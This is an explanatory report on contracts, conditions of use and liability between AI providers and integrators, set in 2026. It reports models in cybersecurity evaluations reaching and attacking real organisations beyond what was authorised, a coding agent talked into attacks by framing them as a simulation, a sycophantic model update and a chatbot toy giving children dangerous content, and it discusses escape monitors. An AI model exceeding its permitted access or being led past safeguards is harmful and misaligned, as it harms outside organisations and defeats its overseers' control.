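A provider's interface cannot control an output after it leaves. Anthropic allows Fable 5.1 to find vulnerabilities in software but not to write exploits for them. Someone could give its list of vulnerabilities to an unfiltered open model and have that model write the exploits, so the attack could happen even if Anthropic's restriction held in every conversation. Since August 2026, European rules have required Anthropic to add an invisible watermark to the text of new models. The watermark can indicate that Claude probably wrote a text, but it contains no information about the user or what anyone did with the text.

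The provider also cannot make a person review the result. OpenAI's tools for repairing security flaws rely on the customer's engineers to check each repair before they adopt it. OpenAI could add a button that an engineer has to press, but this would record only that somebody pressed it, not whether they had checked the repair.

A provider also cannot see who is using an integrator's product. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that in August 2026 hackers used the agent in Cursor, a programming tool, to attack seven companies after persuading it that a break-in was only a simulation. In the 2025 campaign, too, the attackers had posed as a security firm doing defensive tests. A provider that verified Cursor would have learned nothing about Cursor's users. When a reseller is involved, the provider may know neither the product nor the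 people who use it. It can require resellers to check their customers, but it then relies on the reseller's declaration of who the users are.

### Objections to enforcement

Customers lose privacy when a provider enforces its conditions by monitoring their use. Security firms are affected most, because the programme that removes filters requires data retention and their requests may describe their clients' weaknesses. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* adds that safety monitoring is now close to possible government access. Anthropic has responded with a system that scans data while it stays in the customer's own cloud. It developed the system with more than 100 customers, but the system was still in private testing in November 2026. In the meantime, eligible companies could use the models without data retention.

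Filters also block legitimate work. OpenAI accepts that Astra's safeguards will sometimes do this, including on long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reported that under 5% of sessions triggered its safeguards, and that some of those sessions were harmless. Anthropic later reported about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Claude Code with Fable 5.1, and about 60% fewer cyber blocks again with Fable 5.2. If these reductions compound, the total fall is 84%, but they cover different products and may not. Neither figure gives the share of honest requests that the filters refuse, which an integrator needs to know. Fewer blocks could also mean more missed attacks, but Anthropic says the newer safeguards are as robust as the old ones.

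Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak's Blue tier leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed. The complaint becomes stronger as open models catch up with the providers' best. It is a better argument for fast verification than for removing the filters, because removing them would give attackers the stronger model too. Anthropic aims to answer Defense applications within a few days, but reviews for the Red Team tier can take weeks, and individual researchers cannot apply for it.

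The provider also gains power over its customers, which it can use for purposes other than safety. iTnews reports that Fable 5 had a covert control that made the model less useful to anyone it detected building a competing frontier model. Such a control would weaken the contract's guarantee without notice. It can also be triggered by mistake, and an integrator whose results suddenly worsened could not tell whether its own software was at fault.

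Anthropic could reply that a notice would help the people it is trying to stop, who could vary their requests until the notices ceased. That is a fair reason to hide when a control acts, but it doesn't justify hiding how often controls act. If the provider published the share of ordinary requests on which its covert controls act, the retailer could add that share to its bound on failures.

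## What happens when an integrator breaks an assumption unnoticed?

Because a provider cannot enforce every condition, an integrator can break one without either firm noticing. Suppose an engineer at the retailer adds customers' delivery notes to the system prompt on 1 March so that the agent can answer questions about late parcels. The refund guarantee no longer holds for conversations that include these notes, but nobody gets an error message. The retailer's safety case still contains the claim about the prompt, supported by a successful test from February, so a reader cannot tell that the claim is now false.

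The losses may not raise an alarm either. Suppose the notes corrupt the prompt in 2% of the retailer's million conversations a year, and the model requests an improper refund in 10% of those. If each refund is $50, the most the agent can pay without approval, the retailer loses about $275 a day, or $100,000 a year. It had expected to lose at most $5,000 a year. But $275 is far below the daily limit of $10,000, and an accountant might blame a bad courier for the extra refunds. A weekly check of the prompt would have limited the loss to about $1,900.

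### Four causes

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | The engineer has never seen the provider's conditions | An automatic test that blocks a software release if customers' text reaches the system prompt |
| Drift | The prompt grows by a few lines a month until it passes 2,000 words | A check that runs every day, or test results that expire |
| Cost-cutting | A manager halves the number of staff who approve refunds | Software that holds any refund nobody has approved, and planted errors whose results go to someone outside the manager's budget |
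| Deliberate evasion | A firm declares that it runs a shop, then resells its access | Evidence that the firm doesn't control, such as hardware attestation or a test purchase |

Clearer documentation would help the engineer, but it would not stop the reseller, who has already read the conditions. Closing accounts deters resellers, but a provider that closes an account after every violation gives honest integrators a reason to hide their mistakes. The provider would probably learn of more violations if it were more lenient with integrators who report their own.

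The cause can also change over time. If the engineer learns about the condition in May but leaves the delivery notes in the prompt because removing them is expensive, the innocent mistake becomes cost-cutting. An investigator therefore needs to know when the condition failed and when somebody first knew about it.

### Tests that were not isolated

In 2026, four AI companies relied on the false assumption that their models could not reach anyone outside a test. They had hired Irregular, a security firm that builds simulated computer networks, to measure how well the models could hack into those networks. Companies usually run these tests with the model's safeguards switched off, so the guarantee that the test would not harm outsiders depended on the model being isolated. Irregular was the integrator, since it built the model's surroundings.

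Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew this, and attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, cites a source who said that the AI companies and Irregular were not fully aligned on procedures and safeguards, and that such evaluations typically have internet access. If that is right, each side may have followed its own idea of the test. Anthropic assumed that the models were isolated, but no guarantee from Irregular discharged that assumption.

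Irregular could have tried to open a public website from inside the environment before each run. A single attempt from an affected environment would have revealed the open connection. Anthropic could have monitored the logs as the tests ran, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, and sampling is a poor way to find rare events. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had attacked a real organisation. A reviewer would have had to read about 55,000 randomly chosen transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of those six.

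Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains why its own monitoring was of little help. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Existing monitoring tools also flag most of the hacking that the test asks for, so a real attack does not stand out. A monitor for the assumption itself would avoid this problem, because any connection to the public internet from an environment that should be sealed is a violation. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected anything either.

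Anthropic at first dated the earliest incidents to April. In August, while preparing transcripts for the evaluation organisation METR, it found runs that its search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that these included an incident from January. Anthropic had therefore wrongly assumed that its first review covered every run with internet access. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further incident of similar severity. The original error had lasted at least from January until 23 July, when Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations. Anthropic had begun to look only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack two days earlier.

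The other three companies relied on the same contractor:

- **OpenAI** also told its models that they had no internet access. OpenAI (2026) learned from Irregular on 29 July that this was false, and published the incident on 4 August without saying when the tests had taken place.
- **Meta** confirmed on 5 August that its Muse Spark model had done something similar, and attributed the internet access to a misconfiguration by Irregular. According to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*, Irregular called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed.
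- **Google** had the same problem in tests in May. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report* states that Irregular informed Google at the end of July, about two months later. Google confirmed the incidents publicly on 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked about them.

Irregular also assumed that no real company used the name it had invented for the target of one test, but a real website did. In its post, Irregular attributes this to human oversight, adds that the website was not widely known, and warns that someone can register a matching name after a test has been designed. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes the computer scientist Alan Woodward, who objects that these are three different causes and that Irregular does not specify which one applied. The cause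 matters because Irregular plans to recheck its environments before each run, which would catch a name registered later but might miss an obscure website again if the method stayed the same.

In a test the same month, AISI deliberately gave the models internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. It named the networks they could attack but did not explain what they could do on the open internet, and some models took actions there that AISI had not authorised. The test began on 25 July. On 28 July, monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and AISI contained the activity within about an hour. AISI had also wrongly assumed that the models would use the internet only for legitimate purposes. But its monitoring did not depend on this assumption, and the error lasted three days, compared with six months in the other case.

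### Products that outsiders caught

People can discover violations in commercial products just by using them. In November 2025, the PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, published tests of toys with built-in chatbots. One was Kumma, a teddy bear from FoloToy that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The bear told testers where to find knives and matches and discussed sexual topics in detail. It behaved worse in longer conversations, so a short test could have missed the problem. OpenAI suspended the developer for violating its policies, which prohibit uses that endanger or sexualise minors. FoloToy withdrew the bear for a safety review and resumed sales before the end of the month.

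OpenAI could not have seen from a single request that a child was holding the bear. But FoloToy was openly selling it as a toy, so an OpenAI employee could have found it by searching for children's products that advertised GPT-4o, and bought one. Providers can check some conditions more easily by examining the products built on their models than by examining the requests they receive.

The second case began in January 2024, when a political group supporting the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips launched a chatbot that imitated him. A start-up called Delphi had built it on OpenAI's technology, although OpenAI's rules prohibited political campaigning and impersonating people without their consent. *The Washington Post* reported on the bot and asked the group about the rules. OpenAI closed Delphi's account within days and said the developer had knowingly violated its policies. Anyone could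 visit the bot's website, so the violation was unnoticed only in the sense that nobody had compared the product with the rules.

These two cases show that a provider can act quickly once it knows about a violation, and that outsiders can alert it to violations it has missed. A provider could make such reports easier by publishing its conditions in a form that customers and journalists can test, and by giving them an address for reports. The cases can't show how often providers miss violations, because the public seldom hears about those that providers find themselves.

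### When the provider breaks the assumption

An integrator can also lose its guarantee without changing anything. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a GPT-4o update in ChatGPT that made the model much more sycophantic. Users noticed that it praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI changed the system prompt two days later and began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day. It later explained that its standard tests and a user trial had looked good, though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy.

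Integrators that had named a dated version of GPT-4o could keep using it, but OpenAI also offered a model name that always referred to the version ChatGPT was using. A retailer that used this name would have had a more sycophantic model for those few days, while its safety case still contained evidence about the old one. The provider's own tests might not have revealed the change, because nobody was measuring sycophancy.

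The retailer can protect itself by requesting a fixed model version, recording which version wrote each reply, and sending the model the same 500 test conversations every night. If the share of improper refund requests rises, the retailer learns about the change the next morning, even if the provider hasn't announced it.

The provider can also withdraw a model suddenly. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, which forced Anthropic to suspend access. The government had lifted the restrictions by 30 June. An integrator would normally notice a suspension at once because its requests would fail, but many scaffolds switch to another model automatically when the first one is unavailable. The refund agent then keeps running on a model for which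 the retailer may have no evidence, and the only trace of the switch may be a line in a log. To avoid this, the retailer should test its backup model in advance or send refund requests to staff until the original model returns.

### Stop, restrict, notify or re-test

A contract can specify what each firm must do when it discovers that a condition has failed. Firms already use four responses, although they have mostly chosen them after a failure.

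**Stopping** is the fastest way to prevent further harm. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found signs of internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that can stop a task automatically. It monitors for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The stopping mechanism also needs testing beforehand. In the January incident, according to CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*, the model could not reach its target and tried to quit eight times, but a misconfiguration prevented it. The session ended only when the model reached its usage limit.

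**Restricting permissions** keeps part of the service running. Semafor reports that Irregular has cut off internet access for the models it tests. This protects outsiders, but Irregular had argued that some tests need the internet to be realistic, so the restricted tests are weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability. Similarly, if the retailer sends all refunds to staff, it prevents wrong payments but makes honest customers wait.

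Notifying the other firm matters most when several customers share a supplier. Anthropic told Irregular and the affected organisations about the incidents on 27 July, three days after it identified them. Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. AISI took six days to tell OpenAI about its own test. Google notified the three companies and the federal authorities, but saw no need for a public announcement because its model had stopped on its own and done no harm. Nobody had agreed a deadline or a rule about what to disclose. OpenAI has since said it will set clearer notification procedures and agree with testers on scope, isolation, monitoring and when to stop.

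A notice also needs enough detail for the recipient to act on. The Record's critics complained that Irregular gave no total number of incidents, no dates and no names of people responsible for the repairs. AISI's report on its own test included the number of incidents and when they were detected.

Re-testing establishes whether the guarantee applies again. Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the isolation before every evaluation. It also asks them to check that the task can be solved, because a model with an impossible task is more likely to look for other routes. And it wants them to write "You should not access the internet" in the prompt instead of "You do not have internet access", which becomes false if someone opens a connection by mistake. The model may then treat real systems as part of the simulation. The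 instruction not to access the internet is a second protection that still applies if the isolation fails, though the model may disobey it.

For the refund agent, the provider and the retailer could combine the four responses in one clause:

If either firm learns that customers' text has entered the system prompt, the payment software sends every refund to staff until the retailer fixes the fault. The firm that finds the fault tells the other within 24 hours and gives the date of the last successful check. Before the agent resumes, the retailer repeats the check and reviews every refund paid since that date.

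The date in this clause prevents the retailer from reviewing too short a period. When a firm discovers a violation, it knows only that the condition was true at the last successful check. If the retailer counted from the first suspicious refund instead, it could miss earlier ones, just as Anthropic's review initially reached back only to April. Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic also gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the known incidents, so that METR can look for earlier ones.

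## Who is responsible when a condition of use is broken?

A clause like this settles what the two firms do next, but not who pays for the refunds the agent has already made. That depends first on the terms the retailer accepted when it opened its account. If someone outside the two firms is harmed, or a regulator steps in, it also depends on laws that the firms cannot override by contract.

### What the provider's terms leave to the integrator

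Suppose the delivery notes cost the retailer $100,000 in a year. Under the standard business terms that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025, the retailer would almost certainly bear the whole loss. Both companies disclaim warranties and limit their total liability to roughly what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A retailer that spent $30,000 on the model in that period could recover at most about $30,000, even if it proved that the provider's change to the model caused the loss.

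Providers' terms mostly restrict what their models are used for. OpenAI's usage policy prohibits automating high-stakes decisions, such as hiring or credit, without human review. Anthropic requires a qualified professional to review outputs in some consumer products that give legal, medical or financial advice. Google's terms for its Gemini interface exclude services aimed at people under 18. A provider that finds a breach can suspend the account. Technical conditions, such as keeping customers' text out of the system prompt, usually appear only as advice in developer guides. An integrator can therefore ignore them, and invalidate the test results it relies on, without breaching the terms.

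The providers' promise to defend customers against copyright claims, called an indemnity, comes closest to an assume-guarantee contract. Google and OpenAI withdraw it if the customer switched off or ignored the filters they supplied. OpenAI also withdraws it if the claim arises because the customer altered the output or combined it with other products. The indemnity covers legal costs and does not specify a failure rate. A customer that breaks the usage rules must also defend the provider against claims that result, and OpenAI extends this to claims about the customer's own application.

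### What EU law makes a provider disclose

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk and has separate rules for general-purpose models. It uses "provider" for both the firm behind a model and the firm behind a finished system, so the retailer would count as the provider of its refund agent. Here, "provider" still means only the firm behind the model.

Under the official text, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, a provider must give integrators documentation that lets them understand the model's capabilities and limitations well and meet their own duties under the Act. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents. Some of them could serve as parts of a contract:

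| Item in Annex XII | Possible part of a contract | Can someone check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum size of inputs | Assumption | Yes, the provider's server can |
| Acceptable use policy | Assumption | Partly, by watching traffic over time |
| Intended tasks and kinds of system | Assumption | Only if the provider words them precisely |
| Format of outputs | Guarantee | Yes, the integrator's software can |

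The annex requires the provider to disclose the type and origin of the testing data, from which the retailer could at least learn whether the tests included customer-service conversations. It does not require failure rates or the conditions under which the provider measured them. Evaluation results belong in a separate file, which the provider must show on request to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The office can therefore obtain the numbers that the retailer needs for its safety case, but the retailer has no clear right to them.

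Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, is more optimistic and concludes that integrators will receive what they need for their own risk management. He likens the required documents to model cards, which describe a model's benchmark results and known failure modes. The annex supports his conclusion only through the general duty to explain limitations. An integrator could argue that understanding a model's limitations well requires knowing how often it fails and in what setting. But a provider could answer that it has supplied every item the annex lists and that the rest is a trade secret, which Article 53 protects. Providers of free, open-source models don't have to supply the documentation unless the model is powerful enough for the Act to class it as a systemic risk.

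The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signatories can rely on it to show that they comply. Under its transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025), signatories complete a standard form that marks which items go to integrators, and they must keep the information fit for its purpose as technology changes. They must also publish a contact address and answer integrators' requests for further information they need, normally within 14 days. The right to ask may prove more useful than the form. For example, the retailer could ask which system prompt the provider used in its refund tests, although the provider could still refuse to reveal trade secrets.

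The Code's safety chapter applies only to the most capable models and covers integrators much less. For example, Commitment 8, on responsibility for risk, divides oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance among people within the provider's organisation, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

Enforcement has only begun. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

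### When an integrator takes on heavier duties

The Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which include software for recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. A refund agent is not normally high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 25* makes another firm responsible for a high-risk system if the firm puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or creates it by changing the purpose of an ordinary system. The retailer would meet the third condition if it subscribed to a general chat assistant and used it to rank job applicants.

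The assistant's original supplier is then no longer responsible for that particular system, but it has to help the new provider. Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment of July 2026, the supplier must provide technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing. This is close to what Barrett and colleagues asked AI developers to supply with their models. But a supplier can avoid these duties with one sentence in its terms that clearly rules out high-risk uses, and an integrator that ignores that sentence has to meet the high-risk rules without the supplier's help.

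When a firm builds a high-risk system on someone else's model, Article 25 also requires the two firms to specify in writing the information, technical access and other help that the builder needs to comply. The Omnibus added AI models to the components this rule covers. The rule exempts open-source components other than general-purpose models. The agreement could contain assumptions and guarantees, because the builder must tell its customers how accurate the system is and which foreseeable circumstances could change that. It would struggle to do this without the same facts about the model.

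These agreements are not yet compulsory because the Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 25. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and the European Commission's *General FAQ* give the main dates, and National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* gives the original deadlines.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers, including Article 53 |
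| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine model providers |
| 2 August 2027 | Article 53 for models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for products such as medical devices, toys and lifts (originally August 2027) |

The Omnibus left some questions about shared responsibility open. In June 2026, the AI Office was still drafting guidelines on duties along the value chain and on what counts as a substantial modification, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

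An integrator can also become the provider of a new general-purpose model by modifying an existing one. The Act does not say how large the change must be, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. Under the Commission's guidelines, the modification must use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of a fixed figure, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives as 10²³ operations for ordinary models and 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk. The new provider has to document only its own changes. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

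Almost no integrator will reach this threshold. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens. If the retailer fine-tuned the smallest of them on 5,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each, three times over, it would process 15 million tokens. Computing power grows roughly in proportion to tokens, so the retailer would use about a millionth of the original amount. Yet 100 harmless examples were enough to make a model of this size answer most harmful requests in experiments by Guo and colleagues. The threshold is easy to apply and spares small firms a lot of paperwork, but it does not measure whether the provider's evidence still covers the modified model.

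### Product liability

The AI Act does not provide compensation, but people harmed in the EU can seek it under the new Product Liability Directive. Member states must write the directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to private property and for the loss of private data. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

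The directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's device or in the cloud. A model built into a product can therefore be a component, and its provider a component manufacturer. A talking bear that ran on GPT-4o told testers where to find matches. If a company sold a similar bear in Europe in 2027 and a child was burned, the company would be liable for a defective bear. The model's provider would also be liable if the model was defective and made the bear defective. Each would owe the family the full amount, though the family could collect it only once. Neither could use its terms of service to limit what it owed them.

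A condition of use protects the provider less under the directive than in its contract with the integrator. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, given its reasonably foreseeable use. According to the preamble, that use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a lapse of concentration or the behaviour of children, and warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. The provider has a better defence if it can show that the defect came from the design of the bear, for instance if the toy maker wrote a careless system prompt.

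A toy maker that knowingly breaks a condition of use differs from a child who plays with a toy in an unexpected way. Courts will have to decide whether a provider should foresee the toy maker's breach. They will also have to distinguish a defective model from one that only gave wrong information, because the directive does not treat information as a product.

Whoever compensates the family can try to recover the money from the other firm, subject to their commercial terms. If the toy maker pays first, the provider's liability cap may limit what the toy maker gets back. If the provider pays first, it can invoke the toy maker's promise to indemnify it. The directive does not help the refund retailer, since it protects only natural persons and does not cover purely financial losses.

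### American laws and two cases

The United States has no equivalent federal statute, and state laws differ on a company's liability when someone else misuses its system. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The provider and the integrator can still blame each other, because the law keeps defences based on causation, foreseeability and shared fault. Texas's AI act, which took effect at the same time, prohibits developing or deploying AI systems with certain harmful intentions. It protects a company from liability under the act if another person used its system in a prohibited way.

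California also requires companies that train the largest models to publish the models' intended uses and any general restrictions or conditions on use. Like Annex XII, the law does not require these conditions to be specific.

Courts have decided little so far, but in 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, ruled on a case much like the retailer's. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. So if the refund agent promises a customer $80 by mistake, the retailer may have to pay, whatever caused the error. The tribunal did not consider whether a supplier of the chatbot should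 share the loss.

A Florida case came closer to that question. A mother sued Character Technologies and Google after her son's suicide, which she linked to his conversations with Character Technologies' chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge let her product liability claims proceed, including the claim against Google as a component maker. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether a model's supplier is liable for what an integrator builds.

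### Should the law regulate firms that modify models?

Because the one-third threshold exempts nearly every integrator, some researchers have considered other rules. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares three policies. It defines a downstream developer as anyone who modifies another firm's model, including by fine-tuning it or adding a scaffold. The retailer would qualify even if it never changed the weights.

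Lawmakers could regulate these firms directly, so that a regulator could act against a dangerous modification without waiting for the provider. However, there are thousands of such firms, and the costs would fall hardest on small ones. Many firms also lack the access to the model they would need to find the risks they have created. If every firm had to write safety cases, there might not be enough experts to write or review them well.

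The second policy places the duty on the provider, which might have to test how modifications affect its model, monitor fine-tuning, check customers' identities or leave a safety margin for likely changes. This keeps the number of regulated firms small and builds on what several providers already do. But no provider can predict every modification, and most of these measures stop working once it releases the model's weights. A provider responsible for its customers' changes might also forbid harmless changes or store customers' conversations for longer. And a company could avoid the rules by setting up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the parent isn't allowed to do.

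Governments could also leave regulation unchanged, clarify how ordinary negligence law applies and publish voluntary guidance. This option costs the least, and negligence law can deal with harms that no rule-maker foresaw. But it applies only after someone has been harmed, and victims would struggle to prove which firm was careless.

Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance and duties on providers now, with direct rules for some modifiers later if harm from modified models continues. Under the test they sketch, those rules would cover a firm only if it modified a model that the law already regulates, and either knowingly weakened the safeguards or had other reasons to believe that its changes created unacceptable risks. The firm would have to register and show that the risk was still acceptable, for example because the original safety case still held.

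Teichmann calls the boundary for modifications one of the Act's largest grey areas, and suggests asking how far a modification alters the model's behaviour, or whether it puts the model to a high-risk use. This test tracks the model's behaviour more closely than a compute threshold can. Williams and colleagues cite research in which most of the post-training improvements studied raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training.

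An honest integrator may not notice what it has changed. A retailer that fine-tunes a model on its own polite conversations does not intend to weaken refusals, and may have no reason to suspect that it did. Williams and colleagues would count an explicit warning from the provider as a reason to suspect it. A precise warning, such as "we tested no version fine-tuned on more than 1,000 examples", would tell the retailer when to test again. But providers would have an incentive to warn against every modification, since a broad warning takes little effort and moves the duty to their customers.

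## Can a general-purpose model be sold with narrow conditions?

If a provider warns against every modification, its contract covers almost nothing the retailer does. But a provider can promise very little that would hold for every possible use. Providers make their money by selling one model to many different customers, so how broad they make the contract affects their income as well as their engineering.

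### Two contracts for one model

Suppose the provider wants to promise the same failure rate b to every customer. If rᵢ is the model's failure rate in deployment i, the promise is true only if

b ≥ max rᵢ,

where the maximum runs over all the deployments that the contract covers. Adding a deployment can raise this maximum but never lower it. Suppose the model fails in one conversation in 10,000 at the shop and in one in 200 at a pharmacy, where it answers questions about medicines. A contract for both has to allow one failure in 200, which is 50 times the rate the shop could have had. Publishing the average would not help the pharmacy. If 99% of all conversations take place at the shop, the average is about 1.5 failures in 10,000, while the pharmacy still sees 50.

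| | Refund contract | Contract for any lawful use |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | The deployment meets the clause on tools, spending, data, approval, logging and stopping | The customer breaks no law |
| Guarantee | An improper refund request in at most one conversation in 10,000 | The named model version replies, in the requested format |
| Evidence | 30,000 test conversations without a failure | The provider's control of its servers |
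| Customers covered | Shops with a similar agent | Nearly everyone |
| What the retailer still has to show | That it meets the clause | Everything about refunds |

The condition "any lawful use" requires the customer to act lawfully but hardly restricts what reaches the model. A shop can lawfully deploy the model with or without a limiter. The guarantee also has to make sense for every customer, and one about improper refunds is irrelevant to a law firm that drafts leases.

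Neither contract refines the other, since the refund contract promises more and also assumes more. But the provider can offer both on the same model, so that a retailer that breaks the refund conditions is still covered by the general contract.

A provider can also permit uses that its guarantee doesn't cover. Under an assume-guarantee contract, an integrator may use the model outside the assumed conditions but loses the guarantee, whereas a usage policy forbids use outside its conditions. The two kinds of condition look similar in writing, and much of the argument about narrow conditions comes from confusing them.

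### Pressure on usage policies

Providers both loosened and tightened their policies in 2025 and 2026. In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. In September 2025, Anthropic replaced a broad ban on campaign and lobbying content with a narrower one on deceptive or disruptive uses. The same revision added explicit bans on using its models to break into computers. Anthropic also gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026).

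The dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, is the clearest case of a customer pressing a provider to drop its conditions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The department had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, since March 2025. Claude Gov's usage policy allowed things that Anthropic's commercial policy did not, including offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

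Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different main reasons for the restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He considers today's models too unreliable to select and attack targets without a person, and says that the department declined his offer of joint research on reliability. He regards mass surveillance as incompatible with democratic values, even where the law does not yet prohibit it. In contract terms, the provider restricts weapons use because it cannot guarantee that the model will be reliable enough, whereas the surveillance restriction would remain even if the model worked perfectly.

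The Department of War objected to having conditions at all. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, it ordered "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days (Department of War, 2026). It also wanted new models in service within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to test them for each use. Its spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted by WFMD, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. According to Common Dreams, he also refused to let any company dictate terms for operational decisions.

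When Anthropic held to its two limits, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and on 3 March the department formally designated the company a supply chain risk. The next day, Under Secretary Emil Michael was still exchanging contract drafts with Amodei and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

The department had used two separate legal powers, and the courts split:

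- **California.** In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled one designation unlawful, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She accepted that the department may choose any AI vendor it likes.
- **Washington, D.C.** On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge, in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, held that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as such a risk.

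On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided, though Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely. Until the court acts, the department may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

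The two courts also described the conditions differently. Lin found that the usage policy was only a contractual limit. Anthropic could not enforce it technically, see how the department used the model, or alter or shut down a model once the department had it. The appeals court stressed Anthropic's admission that it "encodes restrictions into Claude". Both descriptions can be true, because the policy is a contract term and training separately affects what the model will refuse. A signed waiver removes the contractual limit at once but does not change the training. An integrator can find trained refusals only by testing, and the department and its cloud suppliers did test each new model before using it.

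### What the dispute cost, and what it proves

Anthropic's competitors were willing to sign. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) mentions agreements with eight leading AI companies in May 2026. Levin, in *AI AND THE DOD*, lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX among them and gives the terms as "lawful operational use". Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Yet it went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), so a provider of its size can evidently survive losing a very large customer, though a smaller one might not.

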